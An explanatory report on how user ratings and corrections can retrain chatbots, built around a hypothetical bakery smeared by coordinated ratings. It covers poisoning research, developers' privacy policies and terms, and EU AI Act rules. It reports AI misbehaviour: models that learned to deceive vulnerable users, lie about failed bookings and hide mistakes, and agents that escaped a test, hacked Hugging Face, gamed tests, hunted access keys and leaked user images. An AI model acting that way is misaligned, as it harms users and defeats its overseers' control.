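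Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on a small language model that tags freelancers' résumés with skills, using 25,000 résumés for training. When the group could change both a résumé's text and its label, it gained consistent control by altering fewer than 125 résumés, under 0.5% of the data. It had to alter between 1% and 5% when it could change only the text, and even then it could not reliably control the model's top choice. Users who rate a chatbot's answers are arguably closer to the first case, because they choose both the question and the rating.

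Real groups follow instructions less reliably than the theory assumes. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with some members misunderstanding their instructions, for example by inserting the wrong character. In the worst cases, success fell from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group with 0.25% of the data did better when 10% of its members made errors than a group twice its size did when 40% made errors.

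A group's success also depends on how many users oppose it. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) simulated two groups with conflicting aims. A group with 35% of the combined membership failed completely, while one with 65% succeeded almost every time. The baker's friends could defend the bakery by rating accurate answers up, but only if they knew about the attack and outnumbered the attackers.

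Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) conclude in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to coordinated groups of users. They show that a group's members can pool their data to estimate their chance of success before they act, and that a group with more members makes better estimates even if its share of all users stays the same. This depends on the company training on what the group submits, and *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) points out that users may have no control over that.

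### Harm that an average does not show

A model can also learn to mistreat a minority of its users even when nobody is attacking the model. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist and some users rewarded it for encouraging a harmful wish, such as taking drugs.

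When only 2% of users voted this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background details in the conversation. It encouraged those users and gave everyone else proper advice. The background text described the vulnerable users as gullible, which made them easy to spot, but the effect remained when the researchers removed that description. All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose how they would vote. They argue that the result needs only a small minority of real people to vote this way, which seems plausible given that OpenAI's users rewarded flattery in 2025.

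Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. These tests average over many prompts, hardly any of which resemble a conversation with a vulnerable user. A random sample of real conversations would do better, since about one in 50 would involve such a user. It would not help the baker, though. If users asked about the bakery in 2,000 of 100 million conversations, an audit of 10,000 random conversations would include 0.2 of them on average, so most likely none.

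To find this sort of change, an auditor has to look at particular groups of users and particular subjects, and preferably compare the new version with the old one. Williams and colleagues suggest that a second language model could detect the more blatant cases by reading the chatbot's answers to the kinds of prompts it was trained on, but only the developer has those prompts.

### Defences and what they cost

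Williams and colleagues tried two remedies during training. They first mixed in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved. They then had another model screen out conversations in which the chatbot had behaved badly. This often helped, but it backfired in a travel-booking task. The chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking, which the screening model was less likely to catch.

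Screening by a model can also discard good feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took real cases in which revising an answer with the user's correction fixed a fault and revising it without the correction did not. When asked which revision was better, a strong model chose the corrected one in only 34% to 54% of cases. A developer that used such a model to decide which corrections to trust would discard many of the ones it most needs.

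Statistical filters did no better against the attacks on coding assistants. Sun and colleagues tested three, and the most any of them caught was 55% of the malicious samples in one attack. That filter also flagged 46% of the clean samples, so discarding 46% of the data at random would have worked nearly as well. Against another attack, it caught 18% of the malicious samples and still flagged 46% of the clean ones. A second filter flagged about 2% of the clean samples but caught only 2% to 3% of the malicious ones.

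Developers can look at the accounts instead. Most of the published work concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes set a public ranking and don't retrain any model, but the site has the same difficulty telling honest voters from organised ones. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested checks for repeated votes, voters whose choices look statistically unusual, and votes that contradict the models' past records. Attackers could evade the first check by adding random votes, and the study concludes that a thorough defence is difficult. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) proposes logins, limits on how often a person can vote, and other ways of making each vote harder to cast. These measures would also burden honest users,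 and bought or borrowed accounts would get past some of them.

A single vote from a coordinated user looks exactly like a sincere one. The evidence of coordination is in patterns across accounts, such as a sudden burst of interest in one bakery, which the developer can see only by keeping records that link votes to accounts. Similarly worded prompts might be another clue, but Hillel and colleagues found that their attack worked at least as well when the prompts varied.

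Proof that the votes were coordinated would still not settle whether the developer should ignore them. *Test-Time Collective Action* mentions #DeclineNow, a campaign in which DoorDash delivery drivers jointly refused low-paying orders so that the company's algorithm would raise the pay. The drivers coordinated, but they were sincere. If the bakery had failed its inspection, 400 neighbours who agreed to rate the true answer up would produce the same pattern as 400 liars, and someone would have to check the inspection record to tell them apart.

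Developers can also limit how much any one person's data affects the model. Differential privacy does this by adding random noise during training. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) works out how a group's chance of success depends on its size under such training. However, the noise reduces the influence of honest and malicious minorities alike, so it would also weaken the effect of the 20 accurate examples about the bakery.

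### How far the results apply to commercial systems

None of these teams attacked a product in public use. Sun and colleagues ruled that out on ethical grounds and built their own system instead. Souly and colleagues poisoned a commercial model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they did so as customers who supplied the whole fine-tuning data set, which ordinary ChatGPT users cannot do. The team also did not test whether a backdoor planted early in training would survive the safety training that developers apply later.

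Commercial developers filter their data, combine user votes with other rewards and test new versions before release, but they publish few details. Hillel and colleagues say they could not evaluate these safeguards. Some of the safeguards would probably stop a crude attack, although Meta's team left adversarial ratings in its data.

The experiments therefore show that ratings and corrections can carry a planted behaviour into a model's weights, but not how many users it would take to do this to ChatGPT or Claude. Hillel and colleagues have told major developers about their attack, which may matter if a court asks what those companies could have foreseen. A developer could measure its exposure by having test accounts vote for a harmless invented fact and training a private copy of its model on the results. To run the same test, outside researchers would have to plant the falsehood in a service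 that other people rely on.

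## What developers tell users: terms, settings and update notices

Outsiders who can't experiment on a commercial chatbot have to rely mostly on the privacy policies, terms of use, settings screens and version notes that its developer publishes. Most large developers disclose that they may train on conversations, though a reader may have to search several documents to find this. They write much less about user ratings. The consumer terms of OpenAI and Anthropic do not require either company to announce that it has retrained a model.

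### Six companies' privacy policies in 2025

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines how Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI use people's chats. By some estimates, the six companies had nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The Stanford University researchers collected 28 documents, starting from each company's main privacy policy in May 2025 and following its links. They also opened a new account with each chatbot and collected the policies linked during sign-up and in the settings.

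The team sorted the contents by hand into categories, and a second member checked each person's work. Most of the categories came from the California Consumer Privacy Act, which all six companies must obey when they serve Californians. The act requires a company to list the personal information it collects, where it gets the information and why, but does not prohibit the collection. The team added its own categories for AI training, which existing privacy laws do not address directly.

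King and colleagues concluded that all six companies train on users' chats by default. Their evidence is thinnest for Amazon, whose privacy policy did not mention AI training. They relied instead on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon might keep what people typed to improve its "services, including AI models". They also took "may train" to mean "trains" unless a company explicitly ruled it out. That assumption is sensible for someone deciding what to type into a chatbot, but it can't establish that a company trained on any particular conversation.

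The companies differed more in how long they kept chats. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some of them indefinitely. Google deleted them after 18 months unless the user chose 3 or 36 months. If human reviewers had read a chat, Google separated it from the user's account and kept it for three years.

The developers also differed in how they treated children. Anthropic did not allow users under 18, though it did not verify ages. Microsoft collected teenagers' chats but did not train on them, and Google trained on them only if the teenager opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI allowed users aged 13 and over and described no separate treatment for teenagers, so the researchers inferred that these companies probably trained on teenagers' chats by default. OpenAI has since let parents and guardians with linked accounts control whether a teenager's chats are used for training.

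Only Microsoft listed the personal details it removed from chats before training, such as names, phone numbers and addresses. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that they might de-identify data, and the other three made no such commitment. Removing names does not always make a chat anonymous, because someone who describes their illness, employer and home town may be easy to recognise.

The audit's researchers checked whether each of six companies named user feedback as a source of training data, and found a clear statement only from Anthropic and Google. The other four, including OpenAI and Meta, either did not address it or were ambiguous. Yet OpenAI had just said in a public apology that it had trained GPT-4o on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and Meta's researchers published a paper on heart emojis as feedback the same year. Users could learn more from the apology and the paper about whether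 a rating could change the model than from either company's privacy policy.

The information was also scattered across documents. The researchers needed six to work out OpenAI's practices, and they found that nearly every company's secondary documents described practices that its main policy left out. They add that most companies email their customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the secondary documents.

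### Current settings

OpenAI and Anthropic have updated their documents since the audit, so their rows in the table use the newer versions, except for the entry on OpenAI's chat retention. The other rows show what King and colleagues found in May 2025.

| Developer | Trains on consumers' chats by default | Way to opt out | How long it keeps chats | Ratings and other feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
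| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, for new conversations | Some indefinitely (May 2025) | May train on the whole rated conversation, even after an opt-out |
| Anthropic | The user must choose, but the 2025 prompt had training switched on | Yes, at any time | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | Keeps it for five years |
| Google | Yes | Disputed: the audit's table lists one, but its text found no clear route | 18 months, or three years after human review | Trains on it |
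| Meta | Yes | No clear route | As long as Meta considers necessary | Not specified |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | For a limited time | Not specified |
| Amazon | Yes, according to a notice in the chatbot | Not specified | Some indefinitely | Not specified |

For business customers, data sharing is generally off by default. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* lists it as on for the Free, Plus and Pro plans and off for business, education and API customers (those who connect their own software to the model). An organisation can choose to share, for example by switching on feedback. OpenAI's guide for these customers explains that staff can then click a thumbs-down on its test page to send OpenAI the conversation so far, including any uploaded files. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which businesses get privacy by default and members of the public have to ask for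 it.

Paying for the business tier does not protect a customer from the effects of training on other users' data. A clinic can keep its patients' conversations out of training and still receive a model trained on consumers' ratings, if the developer sells the same version to businesses and consumers.

Opting out does not undo past training, and at OpenAI it covers only new conversations. For single conversations, OpenAI offers a mode called Temporary Chat and Anthropic offers one called Incognito, and both companies promise not to train on conversations held in these modes.

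These settings protect the privacy of the person who uses them but do little for the baker. All 400 accounts could opt out of training and still influence the model through their ratings. Honest users who opt out and don't rate anything may make the group's task easier. In the earlier calculation, there were 20 accurate examples about the bakery against the group's 400, so the failure rate was at most 5%. If opt-outs had removed half of those 20 examples, the maximum would have been 2.5%.

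OpenAI labels its training switch "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues object that this wording is designed to make people feel guilty about refusing. The label is literally correct in one respect, since training on one person's conversation can change the answers everyone gets. On the settings screen, OpenAI presents this change as a benefit and does not mention that it could make the answers worse.

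The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, notes in its guide *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that many AI tools collect data on how people use them unless users opt out. It argues that people should always be able to refuse to have their data used for training.

### Anthropic's new default

Until 2025 Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if those consumers had explicitly agreed. On 28 August it announced a new policy in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). The policy applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including use of the coding tool Claude Code through those plans, but not to business, government, education or API customers.

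New users made their choice while signing up. Existing users saw a pop-up window and could accept the new terms immediately or defer the decision until 8 October. After that date, they had to choose a setting to keep using Claude. Anthropic had postponed this deadline from 28 September, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

Anthropic described this as giving users a choice, while others described it as a change of default. The research firm EMARKETER reported that the training switch was already set to "on" and that this put the burden on users to opt out. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded the change for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms, and classified it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions have some merit. Anthropic did make every existing user respond, which is more than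 a company does when it quietly edits a policy. But users who clicked "accept" without touching the switch agreed to training, perhaps without noticing.

Agreeing also extended the storage period from 30 days to five years. Anthropic said this would help it develop models and improve safeguards against misuse such as scams. The five-year period also applies to feedback. In a case like the bakery's, an investigator would therefore have old ratings to examine, which could be useful if Anthropic could still connect them to accounts.

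The new terms covered only new or resumed chats. Since Anthropic may use the entire related conversation, one new message in an old chat could probably make all the earlier messages available for training. Anthropic promised not to use deleted conversations in future training. It also excluded files in connected services such as Google Drive from training, unless the user copied their contents into the chat.

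Anthropic has revised the privacy policy twice since then. The January 2026 revision added a separate policy on health data. The July 2026 revision covered connected apps and checks on users' age or identity, and Anthropic repeated in its summary that users can control whether it trains on their conversations.

Its log of these revisions is a fairly good update notice. It dates each change, summarises it in plain language and links to earlier versions, so that anyone can compare two policies line by line. This kind of comparison does not work for models, because a list of changed weights would not show which answers had changed.

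### Responsibility under the terms

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to consumers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. They define what the user types as Input, what the model writes as Output, and the two together as Content. They make the user "responsible for Content" and assign ownership of the Output to the user.

In the bakery case, the terms make a member of the group who coaxes the chatbot into the false statement responsible for it, which seems fair. Oddly, a customer who asks an innocent question some weeks later and gets the same statement from the retrained model is also responsible for it. The terms assign responsibility one conversation at a time and do not cover the effect of one user's rating on another user's answer.

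The terms treat statements from a web search differently. OpenAI disclaims responsibility for "Third Party Output", which can appear when the chatbot browses. So the clause that applies to the baker's problem may depend on whether the chatbot got the claim from training or from a search, and the baker has no reliable way to find out which.

The reader who took the double dose of painkiller would have a contract with OpenAI, which provides the service "as is". Under the contract, users rely on the output at their own risk and must check that it is accurate. OpenAI limits its total liability to $100 or the amount the user paid in the preceding 12 months, whichever is greater, so the limit for someone on a free plan is $100. The terms also require private arbitration for most disputes and bar class actions, although a user can go to a small claims court or reject arbitration within 30 days of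 opening an account. OpenAI acknowledges that some countries and states do not allow such limits, so the reader's rights depend on local law.

The baker may never have accepted these terms. A contract generally binds only the people who agree to it, so OpenAI could not use the $100 limit against a baker who has no account. If the baker has an account, OpenAI might argue that the dispute belongs in arbitration, because its arbitration clause covers any claim relating to its services.

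OpenAI bans "illegal, harmful, or abusive activity", interference with its services and attempts to bypass its safety measures. Its terms don't mention coordinated ratings. A campaign of lies about a bakery would probably count as harmful, and fake accounts would break a separate rule requiring accurate registration information. It would be hard to fault the 400 neighbours under either rule for honestly rating a true answer up. Anthropic's consumer terms address the bakery case more directly. They forbid users to deceive anyone through the service, to operate it with bots unless Anthropic permits it, or to expose other people to harm, including harm to their reputation.

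OpenAI can suspend or close the accounts of users who break its rules. This stops further votes from those accounts but does not undo the effect of earlier votes on a model already trained on them.

The terms differ on whether the company can recover its losses from the people who caused them. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from a legal claim. OpenAI's consumer terms require one only from businesses and organisations, so a marketing agency hired to smear the bakery might have to pay, while 400 private individuals would owe nothing under that clause. Anthropic's terms require one from every user. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, reproduces Anthropic's clause, which covers claims related to a user's breach of the terms, use of the service or "your feedback".

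If the baker won a case against Anthropic, the company could therefore try to recover the money from the people who cast the false votes. It would first have to identify them and show that their votes had caused the false answer. Taken literally, the clause would also cover someone who upvoted a wrong answer by mistake, since it does not require bad faith. A court might be reluctant to enforce it against that person.

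Anthropic also limits its liability to $100 or six months of payments, whichever is greater, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic consumer terms*. Deployers can get some protection from developers. In its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI promises to indemnify API customers against claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property, subject to exceptions. That would not help a clinic whose chatbot repeated the painkiller claim, because the patient's complaint would be about an injury.

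### Announcing a new version

OpenAI promises consumers at least 30 days' notice before it raises subscription prices or makes changes to its terms that materially harm them. It also promises advance notice if it discontinues a service. But retraining a model changes the service, not the terms. OpenAI reserves the right to change its services "in the usual course of developing" them and does not promise notice when it does. Anthropic's terms let it modify its services at any time without notice, according to ConductAtlas. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised in a blog post to announce even subtle updates, but its consumer terms do not require this.

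Developers publish release notes that describe what is new in a version. Developers can't mention a planted falsehood they don't know about, but the baker can use the notes to find out when the chatbot was updated. If it began repeating the claim the day after an update, training becomes a more likely cause than a new web page.

Dated versions would be more useful to deployers. Suppose a developer keeps a model's weights fixed under a name that includes a date and lets customers decide when to move to the next version. The clinic could then ask both versions the same few hundred medical questions and compare the answers. This would have a fair chance of catching the painkiller claim, because a clinic has reason to ask about doses. The public would benefit only indirectly, since few people test a chatbot before they use it. A dated name also doesn't guarantee that the search results or the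 system prompt will stay the same.

System cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities, risks and test results, contain more technical detail. King and colleagues found that in the United States these documents were optional and had no standard format, and they doubted that ordinary users knew about them. A card also normally describes a model at release, so it can include a general tendency to flatter people but not something that users taught a later version.

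Of the four things people may want disclosed, the companies do best on whether they train on conversations. All six companies in the audit gave at least some indication, though Amazon's was only a notice in the chatbot. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms leave the timing of updates to the company. Only two of the six clearly named feedback as a signal they use, and a user who knows that ratings count still does not know whether they count for 10% of the reward or 30%. A developer can report only those effects of an update that it intended or that its tests detected.

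### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 5 September 2026, OpenAI also acknowledged that AI developers had no agreed way to report misalignment found in training, evaluation or deployment, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Misalignment means that a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Earlier that year, OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, had taken over a German wiki and used it to cheat in tests. The company had known for weeks but had not disclosed this when journalists reported it.

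OpenAI disclosed another incident that summer much more quickly. In July its agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI handled this as a security incident and announced it the next day. In a statement quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI said it regarded the wiki episode as a research matter and had usually published that kind of research in documents such as system cards. How soon the public heard about an incident therefore depended partly on how OpenAI had classified it.

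OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing particular incidents as well as the general properties of its models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. It promised a framework within weeks and published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with six reports of concerning behaviour.

Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then assign to one of three tracks. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI will publish cases that are ready to disclose within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which will often involve other organisations, will take longer. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leadership. Security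 concerns and legal obligations can delay publication of the details.

The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI's own staff decide which cases qualify and how fast each one moves. Kai Chen, a research lead on the company's alignment team, told Axios that OpenAI hoped the framework would inform shared standards and regulation. Under an EU code, developers report serious incidents to the authorities, not the public, and the wiki episode does not fit neatly into any of the code's categories, according to TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

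None of the first six reports concerned a model whose behavior had changed because of user feedback. In one, a model being trained tried to hide mistakes and invented missing historical data. In another, a model searched public code for other people's access keys. Another covered two incidents in which models uploaded files to public websites. The first incident was in October 2025, 11 months before OpenAI published the report.

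A false statement about a bakery might never enter this process, because someone at OpenAI would have to notice it and then decide it was misalignment rather than an ordinary chatbot error. The framework seems better suited to cases like the flattering version of GPT-4o, which behaved strangely with many people at once.

### Fifty-three leaked images

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. It had found 53 instances. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) notes that these could be 53 images or 53 users with several images each. The links were not publicly listed, and OpenAI had got most of the material removed before the announcement. It did not say what the images showed.

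The images seem to have come from data that OpenAI held for training, but the published accounts are not quite conclusive. According to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), OpenAI reported that agents in its research environment had sent out "training and evaluation data", most of it not from users. The images could therefore have been in a training set or used for tests. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*, writes that the company had stored the images to train its models and that the agents "apparently" got them from the training data.

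Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that none of the people affected had opted out of training. The Brussels Times describes the same people as having agreed to let OpenAI use their data. Both descriptions can fit consumers who did nothing, if their training setting was on by default. Business customers' data was not exposed in this way unless an administrator had opted in.

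A user who read OpenAI's help pages could have learned that it might train on an uploaded image, but not that an experimental agent with internet access might post the image on another website. OpenAI itself found out that this had happened only afterwards, when it searched its records of the agents' actions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the records ran to petabytes, and the company was working backwards through them month by month.

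OpenAI had passed the images through a filter meant to break the link to their owners, according to The Brussels Times. If the filter worked, OpenAI may be unable to tell the owners that their images were online. Developers face the same problem with ratings, because removing account details protects honest users but also hides who cast the 400 false votes.

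## The EU AI Act on systems that change after release

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms leave the timing of updates to each company, so a binding duty to control or report updates has to come from legislation. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has rules specifically for AI systems that keep learning after release. These rules apply to high-risk systems, meaning those in uses or products the Act lists, such as hiring or medical devices. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and run most chatbots. That chapter, which would cover the chatbot in the bakery case, contains much less about later changes.

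In July 2026 the EU passed a law, known as the Digital Omnibus, that amended the Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke gives the amended text in a marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments postponed the high-risk requirements until December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and until August 2028 for products such as medical devices, but kept the main rules on changes after release. Those rules mostly apply to the "provider", the Act's term for a company that develops a system or model, or has one developed, and releases it in the EU under its own name.

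### Planned and unplanned changes

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that, among other things, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes this feature optional, so the Act covers both systems with fixed weights and systems that update themselves after release.

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. Providers of hiring tools do this check themselves. For some other systems, including many medical devices, an outside body takes part.

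Under Article 3(23), a change made after release is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same customer continues to use the system. The provider may not have to repeat every test. CERRE points to the EU's general guide to product rules, which lets manufacturers skip repeat tests on anything a modification did not affect.

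Article 43(4) also exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn after release. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and included it in the technical documentation. Annex IV, which lists what the documentation must contain, requires a detailed description of these pre-determined changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. The provider must keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years but does not have to publish it.

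Under Article 13(3), the instructions for use given to deployers must describe the pre-determined changes to the system and its performance. An employer that buys a hiring tool should therefore know from the start that the tool will retrain every month. Article 13 does not require another notice for each planned update, so the employer may not know which version rejected a particular applicant.

It is less clear which systems "continue to learn". The Act explains the phrase as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 128 Reassessment of conformity in the event of significant system changes*). That describes online learning such as Cursor's better than periodic retraining, in which staff decide whether to release each version. The distinction may not matter much, because Article 3(23) already excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned from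 its definition of "substantial modification". A provider that planned its monthly retraining carefully could rely on that definition even if the exemption did not apply.

CERRE observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad plan avoids later reassessments, although in CERRE's view the changes must still stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. A plan that promised only "continuous improvement" would also probably not be detailed enough to satisfy Annex IV.

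### A hiring tool retrained every month

Suppose a provider sells a tool that sorts job applications into suitable and unsuitable, and retrains it each month on the latest twelve months of applications. In its conformity assessment, the provider commits to testing every new version on the same 2,000 applications, which experienced recruiters have already judged. It declares that accuracy will stay between 86% and 92%.

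The March version gets 1,780 applications right, or 89%. The provider planned this retraining and the result is within the range, so it can release the version without a new assessment. The April version gets only 1,660 right, or 83%, which the provider did not plan for.

If the provider tests the April version before release and keeps the March one in service, nothing changes for employers, so there is nothing to reassess. If it releases the April version, it has to assess whether the fall in accuracy affects compliance. The Act sets no minimum score, and Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Article 15 also requires consistent performance throughout the system's life and makes the provider declare the system's accuracy in the instructions. Employers would be relying on a figure that was no longer true, so an argument that 83% is good enough for a first sift looks weak.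 The provider would probably have to carry out a new conformity assessment or withdraw the version.

If the provider noticed the fall only after release, Article 20 would require it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately and to inform the deployers. Restoring the March version would probably be the quickest way to comply.

The size of the test also affects how reliable the result is. If a tool's true accuracy is 86%, chance would very rarely bring its score down to 83% or lower on a test of 2,000 applications, but would do so about one time in eight on a test of 200. With the smaller test, the provider might reassess a version that had not got worse, or release a worse one that scored well by chance.

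Accuracy can also shift between groups while the overall score stays within the declared range. Suppose the tool is tested on 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women. The March version gets 890 right for each group, while the May version gets 930 right for men and 850 for women. Overall accuracy is still 89%, which is within the declared range, but there is now an eight-point gap. CERRE gives retraining that affects accuracy across subgroups as an example of a change that could affect compliance. The May version might therefore be a substantial modification, because the provider's plan did not mention a gap.

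A series of minor updates can also add up to a substantial modification. CERRE suggests that the European Commission, which enforces parts of the Act, could consider a periodic check for this. In the example, the declared range already limits how far overall accuracy can drift, so the check would be more useful for properties that the provider has not quantified.

### Feedback loops and data poisoning

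Article 15(4) covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose the hiring tool wrongly ranks graduates of one college near the bottom. Recruiters then interview few of them and hire almost none, so the next month's training data seem to confirm the low ranking. For high-risk systems that continue to learn, the provider must eliminate the risk of such loops or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any loops that remain.

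*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data a model later receives. Another cause is a new X-ray machine that produces images in a different format. Retraining on fresh data is a sensible remedy for the change in image format, but in a feedback loop like the hiring tool's, it would reinforce the mistake. Frequent retraining alone therefore doesn't show that a provider has dealt with a feedback loop.

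To find such a loop, the provider may need to know applicants' ethnicity or health, which EU privacy law treats as especially sensitive. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the July amendments, adds Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards that include deleting the data afterwards. The article also lets other providers and deployers do so for serious biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", but does not require them to look for these biases.

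Under Article 15(5), high-risk systems must withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change how a system is used, what it produces or how well it works. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must include ways to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks on the training data ("data poisoning").

It is unclear how far this rule covers coordinated users. Suppose the hiring tool also learns from recruiters' ratings, and a staffing agency uses 40 legitimate accounts to rate its own candidates up. The agency has permission to use the tool and rate its results, so it is not obviously an unauthorised third party, and a rating button is not obviously a vulnerability. But the provider never authorised anyone to change other employers' results, and the Act describes data poisoning as an attack that tries to manipulate the training data set. Reading the rule to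 cover the agency seems closer to its purpose, though the provider would still have to work out whether 40 similar ratings were an attack or honest opinions.

The Act also does not specify how many false ratings a system must withstand. The statistical filters that Sun and colleagues tested missed much of the malicious data, so a provider could take reasonable measures and still fail to stop a small group. Article 15 places the duty on the provider, not on the people who submit the ratings.

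Under Article 42(3) of the AI Act, a high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity rules if it falls within the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act and fulfils the relevant conditions. The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate law that sets security requirements for digital products in the EU.

### Monitoring and incident reports

Providers can't plan for everything before release, so Article 72 requires them to monitor high-risk systems throughout the systems' lives. They must collect and analyse performance data to check that the systems still comply. The July amendments removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, according to the European Parliament and Council. Deployers must also monitor the high-risk systems they use. Under Article 26(5), an employer with reason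 to think the hiring tool presents a risk must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using it.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, including those that help to identify a substantial modification. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A tool that retrains monthly would go through about six versions in that time. If an applicant complained eight months after being rejected, the logs from the version that rejected them might have been deleted, although the provider would still have to keep the technical documentation.

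Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they happened. It must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. The "reasonable likelihood" test is useful for systems that retrain, because a provider may never be able to prove which change caused a fault such as GPT-4o's flattery.

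Article 73 also requires a provider investigating an incident to inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes. Routine retraining could affect that evaluation too, so a cautious provider would save a copy of the weights and training data before the next monthly update.

The definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. If the May version of the hiring tool unlawfully disadvantaged women, that could be a serious incident. An overdose caused by the chatbot's false statement about a painkiller could also be one, if the chatbot was a high-risk system. The bakery's loss of customers probably would not count, because lost reputation and sales are hard to describe as serious harm to property.

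### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer or other third party that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. It then has to carry out the conformity assessment, keep the documentation and report incidents. An HR department that retrained a bought hiring tool on its own applications could become the provider in this way, unless the seller had planned for such retraining.

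The original provider then no longer has a provider's responsibilities under the Act for that specific system, but it must cooperate with the new provider. Under the amended Article 25, this can include handing over technical documentation, explaining known failure modes and giving access for testing. A company can avoid these duties by clearly stating in advance that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. CERRE notes that companies supplying components for high-risk systems have a related duty with no such exception, and it is unclear how the two fit together.

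CERRE also found no direct duty on the new provider to tell the original provider about the modification. A company that offers a model to thousands of customers through an API may know little about what they have done with it. Customers may also not be told when a vendor changes its product. In one of CERRE's hiring examples, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model underneath the tool with a newer version, and predictive accuracy changes significantly even though the employer has not modified anything.

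A group of users who submit false ratings is unlikely to count as the provider, even though the phrase "other third-party" might seem to cover them if taken literally. The users supplied some of the data, but the company chose to train on it and release the result, so the company made the modification.

### Change plans for medical AI

Medical devices show the appeal of planning changes in advance, but also a weakness of planning them one product at a time. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital that uses AI systems from different vendors. One system estimates a patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors the patient afterwards and raises the alarm sooner if the first system rated the patient high-risk. Under a change plan, the first system's vendor retrains it on a larger and more recent group of patients, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the alarm system was designed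 around the old scores, so it may now perform worse even though its vendor hasn't changed it. The combination could become less safe even if each system complied with its own plan.

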